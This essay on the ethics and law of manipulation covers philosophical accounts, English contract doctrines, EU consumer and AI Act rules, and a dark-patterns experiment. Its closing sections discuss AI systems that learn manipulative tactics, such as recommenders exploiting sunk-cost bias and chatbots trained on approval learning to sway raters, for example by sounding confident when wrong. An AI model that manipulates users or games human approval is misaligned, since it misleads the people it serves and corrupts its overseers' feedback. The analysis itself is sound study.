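Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could conclude that Irving did nothing even pro tanto wrong. A more plausible reply is that he reduced Tonya's autonomy briefly but increased it overall. On this view, the brief loss is why another method would have been better, but given the overall gain, he did not act wrongly on balance. This reply will not satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more autonomy later.

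Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that manipulators do not stop their targets from choosing, and usually need them to choose. Her second is that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, in which people falling in love show themselves at their best, keep each other guessing and try to stir up feelings. She thinks romantic love may require a good deal of this.

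The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to each point. Someone with false beliefs can still choose, but she is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, and we could count that as a loss of autonomy. We can also say that manipulation in courtship isn't wrong if it is of a kind an autonomous person would accept. A man who goes on a date probably welcomes some flirtation and mystery, but he hasn't agreed to let the other person hide a marriage.

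The reply about false beliefs faces a further difficulty. Suppose a misprint in a leaflet, rather than a lie from his doctor, led the heart patient to believe that nobody has died of the operation. He is just as badly placed to achieve his ends, but nobody has manipulated him. If the doctor's lie wronged him in a way that the misprint did not, part of the explanation must be how she treated him.

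### Treating people as things

Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An honest doctor mentions the extra five years of life because they count in favour of the operation. A manipulative doctor treats the patient as a device to operate rather than someone to reason with. She mentions whatever will get him to agree, and a bad reason may work better than a good one.

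This fits Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. But Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. If respecting people meant appealing only to that kind of reason, it would be wrong for a friend to appeal to Tonya's fear of her partner, even though that fear is sensible and may help her stay away.

Massimo Renzo developed the Kantian explanation differently in 2025. He argues that a manipulator's plan depends on the target's ability to reason, so the manipulator does not treat her as a mere object. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) uses the example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence so that his friends will want to do it. They decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting. Knocking them out would not have worked, because Tom needs them to think about what is worth doing and reach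 the wrong conclusion. According to Renzo, manipulators in this way turn people's agency against itself and use it for their own ends.

Irving might object that he is serving Tonya's ends, not his own. Renzo replies that even a benevolent manipulator imposes an end on his target, namely that she achieve her goal. Irving makes Tonya's happiness his end but does not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This is why he ought to prefer another method even though he wants what she wants.

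This reply must distinguish Irving from a friend who argues honestly with Tonya, since that friend also aims to keep her away from her partner. The honest friend's plan allows Tonya to examine the reasons and reject them, while Irving tries to prevent this by misleading her about what her friends will do. Renzo's explanation therefore depends on his definition of manipulation as interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. If critics are right that this definition is too narrow, the explanation is too narrow as well.

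### The badness of mistakes

Noggle's simpler explanation, which builds on his Mistake Account, is that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This gives a sensible result in Tonya's case. By her own judgement, going back would be a serious mistake, and Irving prevents it by causing a smaller one, a false belief about her friends. The smaller mistake is a reason for him to look for another method, but if he cannot find one, preventing the larger mistake may justify what he does.

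In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle himself raises the worry that this account misses something, because people often feel violated by manipulation but not normally by their own mistakes. Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is wrong. The misprinted leaflet and the lying doctor cause the same mistake, but only the doctor gives the patient a reason to feel betrayed.

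Noggle could answer by comparing mistakes with pain. A man who trips and a man who is punched may have equally sore jaws, but only the second has a complaint against somebody. Still, the punch is wrong largely because pain is bad. Similarly, the badness of mistakes could explain why we should not cause them deliberately. This seems right, but it does not explain the sense of betrayal. That requires a further principle about how people may treat each other, which Renzo tries to supply.

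### Only other rights?

All these explanations assume that something about manipulation itself makes it wrong. Sophie Gibert denied this in 2023. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several of her examples of manipulation that she considers not even pro tanto wrong:

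- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping he will take foolish risks.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness partly because he is charming and a family man.
- A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his insecurity about his masculinity.

Each of them makes the target's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks they are acceptable because none of them infringes a right.

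Parmer replies that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that it is wrong simply because it is manipulation, unless something justifies or exempts it. He points out that people do object to such tactics in shops and courtrooms. Where the tactics are acceptable, as perhaps in basketball, the conventions of the competition may exempt the players, because those conventions help produce things people value, such as enjoyment. Gibert also argues that manipulating the hostage taker was not wrong even by default, because nobody owes him an apology for it. Parmer answers that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up plainly needs a justification.

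A harder case for Gibert involves two friends, Molly and Sue, who both like Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is not tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this explanation ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of which rights of this kind people have. The objection seems too strong, since most people already believe in such a right for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

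Gibert's view has more trouble with manipulation that misleads nobody. By exaggerating, Irving infringes Tonya's right not to be misled. If he instead sulks until she promises to stay away, it is hard to name a right he infringes, except a right against being manipulated, which Gibert wants to do without. Gibert could accept that sulking is not wrong, and in harmless cases that may be correct. Noggle repeats a story, for example, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. But that answer seems less satisfactory when a doctor sulks until a patient agrees to chest surgery.

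Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship, and this works better here. A patient relies on his doctor to advise him, and she misuses that role by sulking. If Tonya had once told Irving to do whatever it took to stop her going back, the terms of their friendship might even permit him to exaggerate.

### Is manipulation wrong unless something excuses it?

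Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator seems justified in tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation, which circumstances sometimes cancel, as in a card game, and sometimes outweigh, as with the bomb.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is neither pro tanto wrong nor pro tanto bad, and elsewhere that it is "not even typically bad". One argument is that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. The other is that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

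Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes an ordinary morning full of such manipulation. A parent gets a small daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that dressing faster than her parent will show she is "truly a grown up". This makes the parent late for a meeting, so the parent sends a sensitive colleague a slightly exaggerated account of the delay to keep her from feeling slighted.

Neither argument is conclusive. Even if no single feature makes all manipulation wrong, every case might still have some feature that makes it wrong. And something can be both indispensable and pro tanto bad. We need dentists' drills, but we would still prefer treatment that did not hurt. Likewise, if a plain apology would have satisfied the colleague equally well, sending one would have been better.

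But the examples do give some reason to doubt the presumption. Hardly anyone would ask the parent to justify the game with the pyjamas. People who accept the presumption can reply that this is not really manipulation, or that the circumstances cancel the presumption. The more often they have to say this, the less informative the presumption is. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how broadly people use the word "manipulation", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even with a neutral definition, we would still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

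The two views differ most over what Irving should do before he exaggerates. If there is a presumption against manipulation, he has a reason to look for an honest method first. On Cohen's view, Irving doesn't have that reason just because exaggerating is manipulative, though he may have it because exaggerating is deceptive.

### Responsibility for what one is manipulated into doing

Whether the target is responsible for what she then does is a separate question. Renzo imagines that Al, who dislikes Clint, gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb. She reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. Renzo compares this with two other versions, in which an optical illusion or an honest mistake by Al misleads her. Bianca has equally good evidence in all three cases and uses her judgement equally well. If manipulation removes her responsibility,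 it seems the illusion and the honest mistake should remove it too.

Renzo accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that Bianca is equally responsible in all three versions, but argues that Al's manipulation changes who should bear the harm of stopping her. Al wronged Bianca by leading her to attack an innocent man, so he owes it to her to bear that harm himself. If Clint can save his own life by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al. If Clint can save himself only by killing Bianca, Al cannot protect her by taking her place, and she is as liable as she would be if an illusion had misled her.

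Renzo holds the target responsible only for what she would be responsible for if the facts had been as they reasonably seemed to her, and holds the manipulator responsible for the rest.

| Case | If the facts had been as they seemed | Who answers for what |
|---|---|---|
| Al convinces Bianca that Clint has a bomb | Killing Clint would have been justified | Al answers for the attack |
| Al convinces Bianca that Clint will spill coffee on her dress unless she pushes him, and she throws a heavy object at him instead | Pushing him might have been justified, but badly injuring him would not | Bianca answers for more of the harm than Al |
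| Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful | Killing her would still have been wrong | Othello remains liable for attacking her |

The same principle applies to money. Suppose a salesman manipulates a woman into buying a £900 insurance policy when a £600 one would have met her needs. On Renzo's view, he owes her the extra £300, even if she was capable of reading the policy and is responsible for signing it. This view is attractive because we can hold the salesman to account without treating his customer as unable to think.

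Extreme manipulation, in which someone reprograms another person's whole mind, is harder to judge. According to *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), some philosophers hold that the victim is still responsible if she meets the usual conditions for acting freely, while others think manipulation by another agent differs in an important way from ordinary causes. Irving's exaggeration is very different because Tonya keeps her own values and makes her own decision.

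### When influence cancels consent

Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation invalidates consent, but they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Probably not every wrongful influence invalidates consent, either. Consent waives a right, so its validity depends on whether the influence left the person able to waive that right knowingly and voluntarily. That depends on how the influence affected the person's decision, whereas the wrongness of the influence may depend on the influencer's motives or the trust between the two people.

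A wrongful influence may have no effect on the decision. If the heart patient has already read the true death rate and agreed to surgery, his doctor wrongs him by lying about it afterwards, but his consent is still valid. The effect can also be too slight to invalidate consent. Suppose Irving's exaggeration leads Tonya to rent a flat of her own. She has read the lease, knows the rent and could easily have said no. Irving may have wronged her, but it would be strange to conclude that she never agreed to the lease, particularly since her landlord knew nothing about the exaggeration.

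Conversely, consent can be invalid even when the person who receives it has done nothing wrong. If the patient's brother secretly threatens to kill him unless he has the operation, his agreement is not voluntary. The surgeon who relies on it is blameless only because she could not have known about the threat.

Inferring manipulation from a surprising choice is risky. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's book *Phishing for Phools* describes many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire complained that the book shows "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than its authors. Whether or not she is right about the book, a charge of manipulation can be used to override people's choices. To show that a customer's consent is invalid, we need evidence of what the seller did and how it affected the customer, not only the opinion that the customer chose badly.

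Refusing differs from consenting because a person who refuses gives up none of her rights. Suppose that Irving's exaggeration is the only reason Tonya tells her former partner he may not come into her new flat. The former partner cannot dismiss her refusal on the ground that Irving manipulated her. Even if she would have let him in had she known the truth, she has not given him permission to enter.

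## How the law separates pressure, trickery and persuasion

Judges were deciding which agreements to enforce long before philosophers began comparing definitions of manipulation. In England and the many countries whose contract law grew out of English law, a person can escape an agreement because of duress (illegitimate pressure), undue influence (the misuse of trust) or misrepresentation (false statements). Such an agreement is normally "voidable", meaning it stands unless the victim chooses to set it aside. A deceived buyer can therefore keep a purchase that turned out well.

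### Duress

A person who claims duress has to show that the other side put illegitimate pressure on her, that this caused her to agree, and that she had no reasonable alternative. The first and third requirements closely resemble the two parts of Wertheimer's test for coercion.

It is difficult to decide which pressure is illegitimate. A threat of violence always is, and a threat to break a contract often is. The UK Supreme Court considered lawful threats in *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021). Times Travel was a small Birmingham agency that depended almost entirely on selling the airline's tickets. In 2012, during a dispute with its agents over unpaid commission, the airline gave notice that it would end their contracts, as it was entitled to do, and cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. It then offered Times Travel a new contract if the agency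 gave up its claims for past commission. Times Travel signed to stay in business, and later sued.

The court held that this was not duress. The agency had little choice, but the airline had threatened only what it had a right to do, and it believed it did not owe the money. The judges accepted that a lawful threat can sometimes amount to duress, as in blackmail, but thought this would rarely happen in commercial bargaining. Lord Burrows would have decided differently if the airline had demanded the waiver without believing it had a defence.

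The decision conflicts with Feinberg's view that enough pressure alone amounts to coercion. It also allows for the cases that troubled Berman, in which a threat is wrong although the threatened act is permissible. The judges had a practical reason for recognizing few such cases. If a company could cancel any settlement it signed because it badly needed the other side's business, nobody could rely on a settlement with a weaker company.

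### Undue influence

The sulking doctor makes no threat, so a claim of duress would not help her patient. A claim of undue influence might, because it covers people who misuse another person's trust in them. The victim can prove the misuse directly, but in some relationships a court will presume it.

The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave about £7,000 to the mother superior, Miss Skinner, for the order's work. The rules forbade sisters to seek advice from outsiders without permission. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued six years later for what remained of the money. The Court of Appeal held that she could originally have recovered it, because she had given it under the order's influence and without independent advice. The court did not find that Miss Skinner had deceived or bullied her.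 Miss Allcard lost only because two of the three judges thought she had waited too long to sue.

Under the modern rule, which the House of Lords restated in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the presumption arises when one person trusts another and then enters a transaction with them that calls for an explanation. The trusted person must then show that the other person decided freely, often by proving that they had independent advice. Courts assume the influence exists in certain relationships, including those of solicitors with clients and doctors with patients. If the heart patient gave his doctor a box of chocolates, she would have nothing to explain. If he signed over his house, then even without proof that she had sulked, she would have to show that he had made up his own mind.

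The presumption is useful because influence of this kind leaves little evidence. But a court that applies it may occasionally undo a gift that someone sincerely wanted to make.

Miss Allcard's case also suggests that a court can discount a person's later approval when the original influence might explain it. She would probably have endorsed her gifts while she was in the order, but that approval could not have made them binding. Her six years of silence after leaving did count against her, because by then she was free of the order and could get advice.

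### Misrepresentation

In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), an elderly solicitor wanted a partner who would also buy his house. He told Hurd his practice brought in about £300 a year. The papers he produced showed about £200, and he pointed to another bundle that supposedly accounted for the rest. Hurd did not read the bundle, which contained almost nothing of value. When he found this out, he refused to complete the purchase.

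The Court of Appeal let Hurd withdraw from the contract. Redgrave argued that Hurd could easily have discovered the truth, but the court held that someone who has made a false statement cannot defend the contract by arguing that the other person should not have believed it. Hurd had the evidence in front of him, so the law covers more than covert influence.

A court may set aside a contract because one party made a false statement, even in good faith, although a claim for deceit requires dishonesty. Noggle would say that someone who makes an honest mistake manipulates nobody, and he may well be right. But the court is deciding who should bear the loss, and it can reasonably choose the person who made the statement without accusing him of trickery.

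Contract law usually allows a seller to keep quiet. In England, someone selling a car privately need not volunteer its faults, as long as he does not tell a half-truth about them. Consumer law requires a dealer to reveal more. The law also requires more disclosure from people it expects to look after another person's interests, such as a doctor treating a patient.

### Would the consumer have decided otherwise?

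Few people will go to court over a £30 subscription. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, also allows public authorities to act against a trader. Trzaskowski (2024), in *Manipulation by Design*, sets out the order in which to apply its rules:

1. Is the practice on the Directive's blacklist? If so, it is unfair, and nobody has to prove any effect on consumers.
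2. Is it misleading or aggressive? If so, it is unfair if it leads the average consumer, or is likely to lead him, to make a "transactional decision" that he would otherwise not have made.
3. Does it otherwise fall short of professional diligence, the care one may reasonably expect of a trader? If so, it is unfair if it materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to.

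In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision, just as deciding to buy something does. The case concerned a supermarket's advertisement for a discounted laptop that shoppers could not get.

A practice can be legally misleading whatever the trader intended. In a case that Trzaskowski cites, a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period, and he paid for a few days of television that he did not need. The court treated this as a misleading practice even though the company had made an honest mistake and had misinformed only one customer.

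The second question resembles the better-information test, but it concerns what the consumer would have done without the trader's practice, rather than what she would have done with the same options and more knowledge. The two tests usually give the same result for lies, since removing a lie also corrects a false belief, but they can give different results for pressure. Suppose a salesman refuses to leave a woman's kitchen until she signs for a vacuum cleaner. She knows everything relevant about the machine and his methods, so more information would not change her decision. But she would not have signed if he had left when she asked.

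Many innocent transactions also depend on a seller's practice, such as a purchase that a shopper makes only because of a discount. The Directive avoids condemning these because it prohibits only practices that are also misleading, aggressive or careless. This further condition serves much the same purpose as the moral baseline in Wertheimer's theory, and its borderline cases are just as open to dispute.

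The Directive also avoids some of the difficulty about Thomas, the patient who would choose differently under two fair descriptions of the same operation. If a trader describes a product fairly to a customer like Thomas, there is no unfair practice to remove, and nobody has to discover what the customer really wants.

An authority also does not normally have to establish what a particular customer would have done. It considers how the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, would respond, and this test is not statistical. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Compass Banca* (2024) that such a consumer may still have cognitive biases. Otherwise, a company could argue that a sensible person would never fall for its tricks.

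### Measuring what dark patterns do

Dark patterns are interfaces built to steer users against their own interests, for example by hiding the button that refuses an offer. Online companies can show different versions of a page to thousands of people, so researchers can measure how often a design changes decisions. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) measured this in an American sample that matched the census.

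The participants thought they were answering a survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers told them that they had shown a heightened concern for privacy and that the researchers had therefore enrolled them in an identity-theft protection plan. It would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month, and participants were led to believe that they would have to pay unless they declined. The plan did not exist, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

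The control group could click "Accept" or "Decline". In the mild condition, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason for refusing. People in the aggressive condition also faced up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and a trick question in which clicking "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

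| Condition | People who accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 73 of 644 | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 155 of 600 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 217 of 518 | 41.9% |

The rates were therefore about 2.3 and 3.7 times the control rate, which are increases of 128% and 271%, not the 228% and 371% that the draft reports. The rates exclude people who abandoned the survey during the dark patterns. Counting them as refusals lowers the two rates to 25% and 37%.

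Aggressive dark patterns annoyed people much more than mild ones did. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the case for regulation is strongest for mild dark patterns, since customers' anger will not discourage companies from using them.

They also propose a rule: a dark pattern should be unlawful if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral design. The reason is that a person who accepted is then more likely than not to have done so because of the design. If a is the acceptance rate with a neutral design and b is the rate with the dark pattern, at least

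(b − a) / b

of those who accepted would otherwise have refused. This is (25.8 − 11.3) / 25.8, or about 56%, in the mild condition and about 73% in the aggressive one. The share is higher still if the dark pattern also drove away some people who would have accepted a neutral offer.

This makes the Directive's question about changed decisions measurable, but the result depends on what one tests. The first screen alone raised acceptance from 11.3% to 20.7%, so a company that used only that screen would pass because acceptance less than doubled. A product that 60% of people would buy anyway would always pass, because its acceptance rate cannot double. Luguri and Strahilevitz admit that their rule misses some cases and would add a more flexible test. The rule also requires a prior judgement about which designs are dark patterns, because an honest warning about a dangerous boiler might triple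 the number of people who have theirs repaired.

Luguri and Strahilevitz think there is a plausible argument that customers can cancel agreements obtained through dark patterns under an older contract law doctrine, undue influence. California and Colorado have gone further for personal data. Trzaskowski notes that under their privacy laws, an agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of tricking customers into Prime subscriptions and deliberately making it hard to cancel. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case.

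### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers companies that sell, supply or use such a system, and it applies only when all of its conditions are met. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain these conditions with examples. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final word.

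**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, often by exploiting biases or weaknesses. The Commission includes influence that people notice but cannot resist, so the ban covers more than manipulation defined as covert influence. A system can also count as purposefully manipulative if it learned such techniques in training without anyone intending it to.

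**Impaired informed decision.** The technique must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, or be intended to. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour. This requirement covers both facts about the choice and facts about the influencer's method, which the better-information test can treat separately.

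**Changed decision.** The technique must lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, or be likely to do so, as under the Directive. A subliminal message in a video would therefore fall outside the ban if it neither influenced anyone nor was likely to.

The decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its severity, its duration and the vulnerability of the people affected all matter. The number of victims also matters, but the European Commission adds that the effect on individuals must itself be significant. A chatbot that tricked a million people into overpaying by €3 each would probably not breach Article 5(1)(a), but it could still break consumer law, which has no such threshold.

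Several of the Commission's examples show how these conditions work together.

| Example | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone | Yes, if the harm is significant | It deceives the victim into a harmful decision |
| A well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water | Yes, even if its provider did not intend this | Serious injury is reasonably likely |
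| A chatbot occasionally invents facts, and its provider has warned users and added safeguards | Probably not, outside sensitive areas such as health | Incidental errors are not a deceptive technique |
| A language course uses subliminal techniques that its users know about and accept | No | It is open about its methods and respects their choice |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | The discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health is greater |

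The last example resembles Irving's manipulation of Tonya. Someone who thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong could still object to the chatbot and ask whether it could have helped smokers openly. Article 5(1)(a) does not settle that objection, because it prohibits manipulation only when it is likely to cause serious harm.

The European Commission also contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent, accurate and respectful of people's ability to decide. This description is close to the philosophers' idea of rational persuasion, though it allows appeals to emotion. The Commission adds, less convincingly, that persuasion benefits both sides while manipulation often benefits the manipulator. But an honest salesman may care only about his own earnings, and the teacher who tricked his student into a useful class was trying to help her.

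### Changes in late 2026

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act that included a ban on "nudifier" apps (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), have applied since 2 December. They prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban does not require proof that the system changed anyone's decision. But the consent must be "freely given" and "informed", so pressure and deception could matter when a company claims to have consent.

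On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and put most of its rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and exempts practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface.

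A breach of Article 10 would count as unfair without a separate inquiry under the general test. The proposal also lists designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases it investigates itself. None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. The rules would apply only a year after entering into force.

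Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list but criticise its limits. The Commission could add new digital tricks but not those used in shops or on doorsteps, even though the proposal also covers these. They approve of a clause recognising that a person's circumstances, as well as characteristics such as age or disability, can make them vulnerable. A recent widow, for example, may be an easy target for a few months even if she is normally a careful shopper.

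### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues for a more general protection: a right not to be manipulated, particularly by practices that trick people into giving up time or money. He compares the worst of these to theft. A company that hides a fee until the last screen, or makes a subscription almost impossible to cancel, takes something its customer never really agreed to give.

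The main objection to a general ban on manipulation is that it would be too vague and would catch ordinary persuasion. According to Barnhill, someone who bakes cookies before showing a house to buyers is manipulating them. A charity that chooses its saddest photograph for a leaflet may be manipulating people too. Under a general ban, neither could be sure of acting legally. Cautious people might give up legitimate appeals, and officials could use the ban selectively against campaigners they disliked. In the United States, the ban could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, which extends to advertising that is not misleading.

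Sunstein accepts that vagueness is a serious problem and would start by prohibiting specific practices. This seems sensible, since a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up does not require a definition of manipulation. But designers can work around specific rules, for example by printing "Decline" in pale grey if they may no longer select "Accept" in advance.

The law already uses many vague standards, including "unfair" in the Directive and "illegitimate" in duress, and judges have made them clearer case by case. Vagueness matters much more when a company can be fined 7% of its worldwide turnover, as under the AI Act, than when a trader at worst has to cancel a contract and return the money. The European Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the Act's prohibitions narrowly.

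## What manipulation means when the influencer is an AI system

Philosophers wrote most definitions of manipulation with human influencers in mind, who have aims and can be blamed for how they pursue them. An algorithm may influence millions of people in a way that nobody planned. Suppose a video platform trains an algorithm to keep people watching. The algorithm tries many sequences of videos, and training reinforces those that hold viewers longest. One successful sequence starts people on a very long series, and after ten episodes they carry on because they have already put in so much time, a tendency known as the sunk cost fallacy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example. Many people would call the sequence manipulative if a programmer had designed it to exploit this tendency, but here it came from training, without a programmer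 designing it.

### Does manipulation require intent?

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake, so the algorithm manipulates its viewers whatever anyone intended. But accidents also cause mistakes, and the misprinted leaflet misled the heart patient without manipulating him. Someone who thinks intent is unnecessary could reply that the two influences came about differently. The algorithm keeps recommending long series because they keep people watching, while the misprint's effect on patients does not explain why it is there.

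Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, by contrast, require manipulation to be intentional as well as covert. On their definition, an algorithm without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, though a company can use one to manipulate people. This keeps responsibility with people, but it means nobody manipulated the viewers if the company did not know what its algorithm had learned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing to the system the intentions of its designers or users, or the purpose of the product. It also suggests asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. Foreseeability is probably the easiest of these to establish, but it leaves open whether anyone intended to manipulate.

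Some philosophers, including Jessica Pepp and Sven Nyholm, have considered a looser sense of "manipulation", in which machines can manipulate people without having a human manipulator's intentions. We already say that a virus tricks a cell into copying it, without blaming the virus. In this looser sense, users can say that an AI system is manipulating them, but we need a separate argument to show that anyone has wronged them.

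Klenk's account, on which manipulators do not care whether their methods reveal reasons, seems to fit AI systems well. An algorithm that scores videos only by viewing time takes no account of whether people have good reason to keep watching. But neither does a thermostat take account of reasons, and perhaps only something that could care can be careless. We could instead call the designers careless if they chose to maximise viewing time without checking how the algorithm would do it. Marcia Baron similarly holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. This works less well if the designers tested the algorithm thoroughly and it still learned to keep people watching without good reason, because the viewers are then no better off even though nobody was careless.

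The right answer may depend on why we are asking. We need to know what the company's staff intended or should have foreseen before we can blame the company, but we can decide whether to retrain the algorithm once we know what it does to viewers and why training reinforced that.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues started much of the technical debate by asking what engineers would have to measure. They identified four features that a definition of manipulation might use and explained why each is hard to make precise, but they did not propose a single definition.

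A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a recommender system's recommendations affect a viewer's tastes, and those tastes affect the viewing time the system is trained to maximise, it has an incentive to change the viewer's tastes. The incentive is stronger if training rewards viewing over months rather than minutes, because changing someone's tastes takes time. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and it can behave manipulatively without one. A language model may do so just because it imitates novels and web pages in which people manipulate each other.

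*Intent* is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. They also discuss Henry Ashton's definition, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. It is hard to check what a language model foresees, because its picture of the world is not stored in a form that engineers can simply read.

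Another test of intent is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions affected people differently. Suppose viewers stopped caring about the time they had already spent on a series. A platform that kept retraining its algorithm would soon have one that used another tactic, but an algorithm that had finished training might keep recommending long series. By this test, the intent may belong to the process of training and retraining rather than to the finished algorithm.

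*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. Janice's case makes this hard to accept. She knew her father was making her feel guilty and cancelled her trip anyway. He did not coerce her, and if she resented his tactics, he did not simply persuade her either. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. Most people know that a platform recommends videos to them, but very few know how the recommendation system was trained.

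*Harm* raises the baseline problem again. To tell whether a recommender has harmed someone by changing her preferences, we have to compare them with what they would have become without it. But "without it" could mean random videos, the newest videos first, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. If her politics would have become more extreme anyway, that outcome is not obviously a good standard. Some researchers avoid the comparison by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn.

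Later work kept the four features but relied less on some of them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, used incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative". They treated covertness only as a useful sign of manipulation, because some forms, such as guilt trips, are often obvious. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes what people believe and do. Neither measurement requires a theory of what the model intends.

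### How training on approval can reward influencing the judge

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. In outline, the process is as follows:

1. The model produces answers to many prompts.
2. People judge the answers. They may be paid raters who compare answers, or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training makes answers like the approved ones more likely, often with the help of a second model that predicts what people will approve of.
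4. The developer repeats the process with the updated model.

The training signal records whether the judge approved, not whether the answer was good. The model gets more approval by improving its answers when judges can tell good answers from bad ones, but when they can't, it can also get more approval by changing what they believe or feel. Carroll and colleagues suggest, for example, that chatbots may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because a confident tone persuaded the people who rated them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the raters may not know that it happened.

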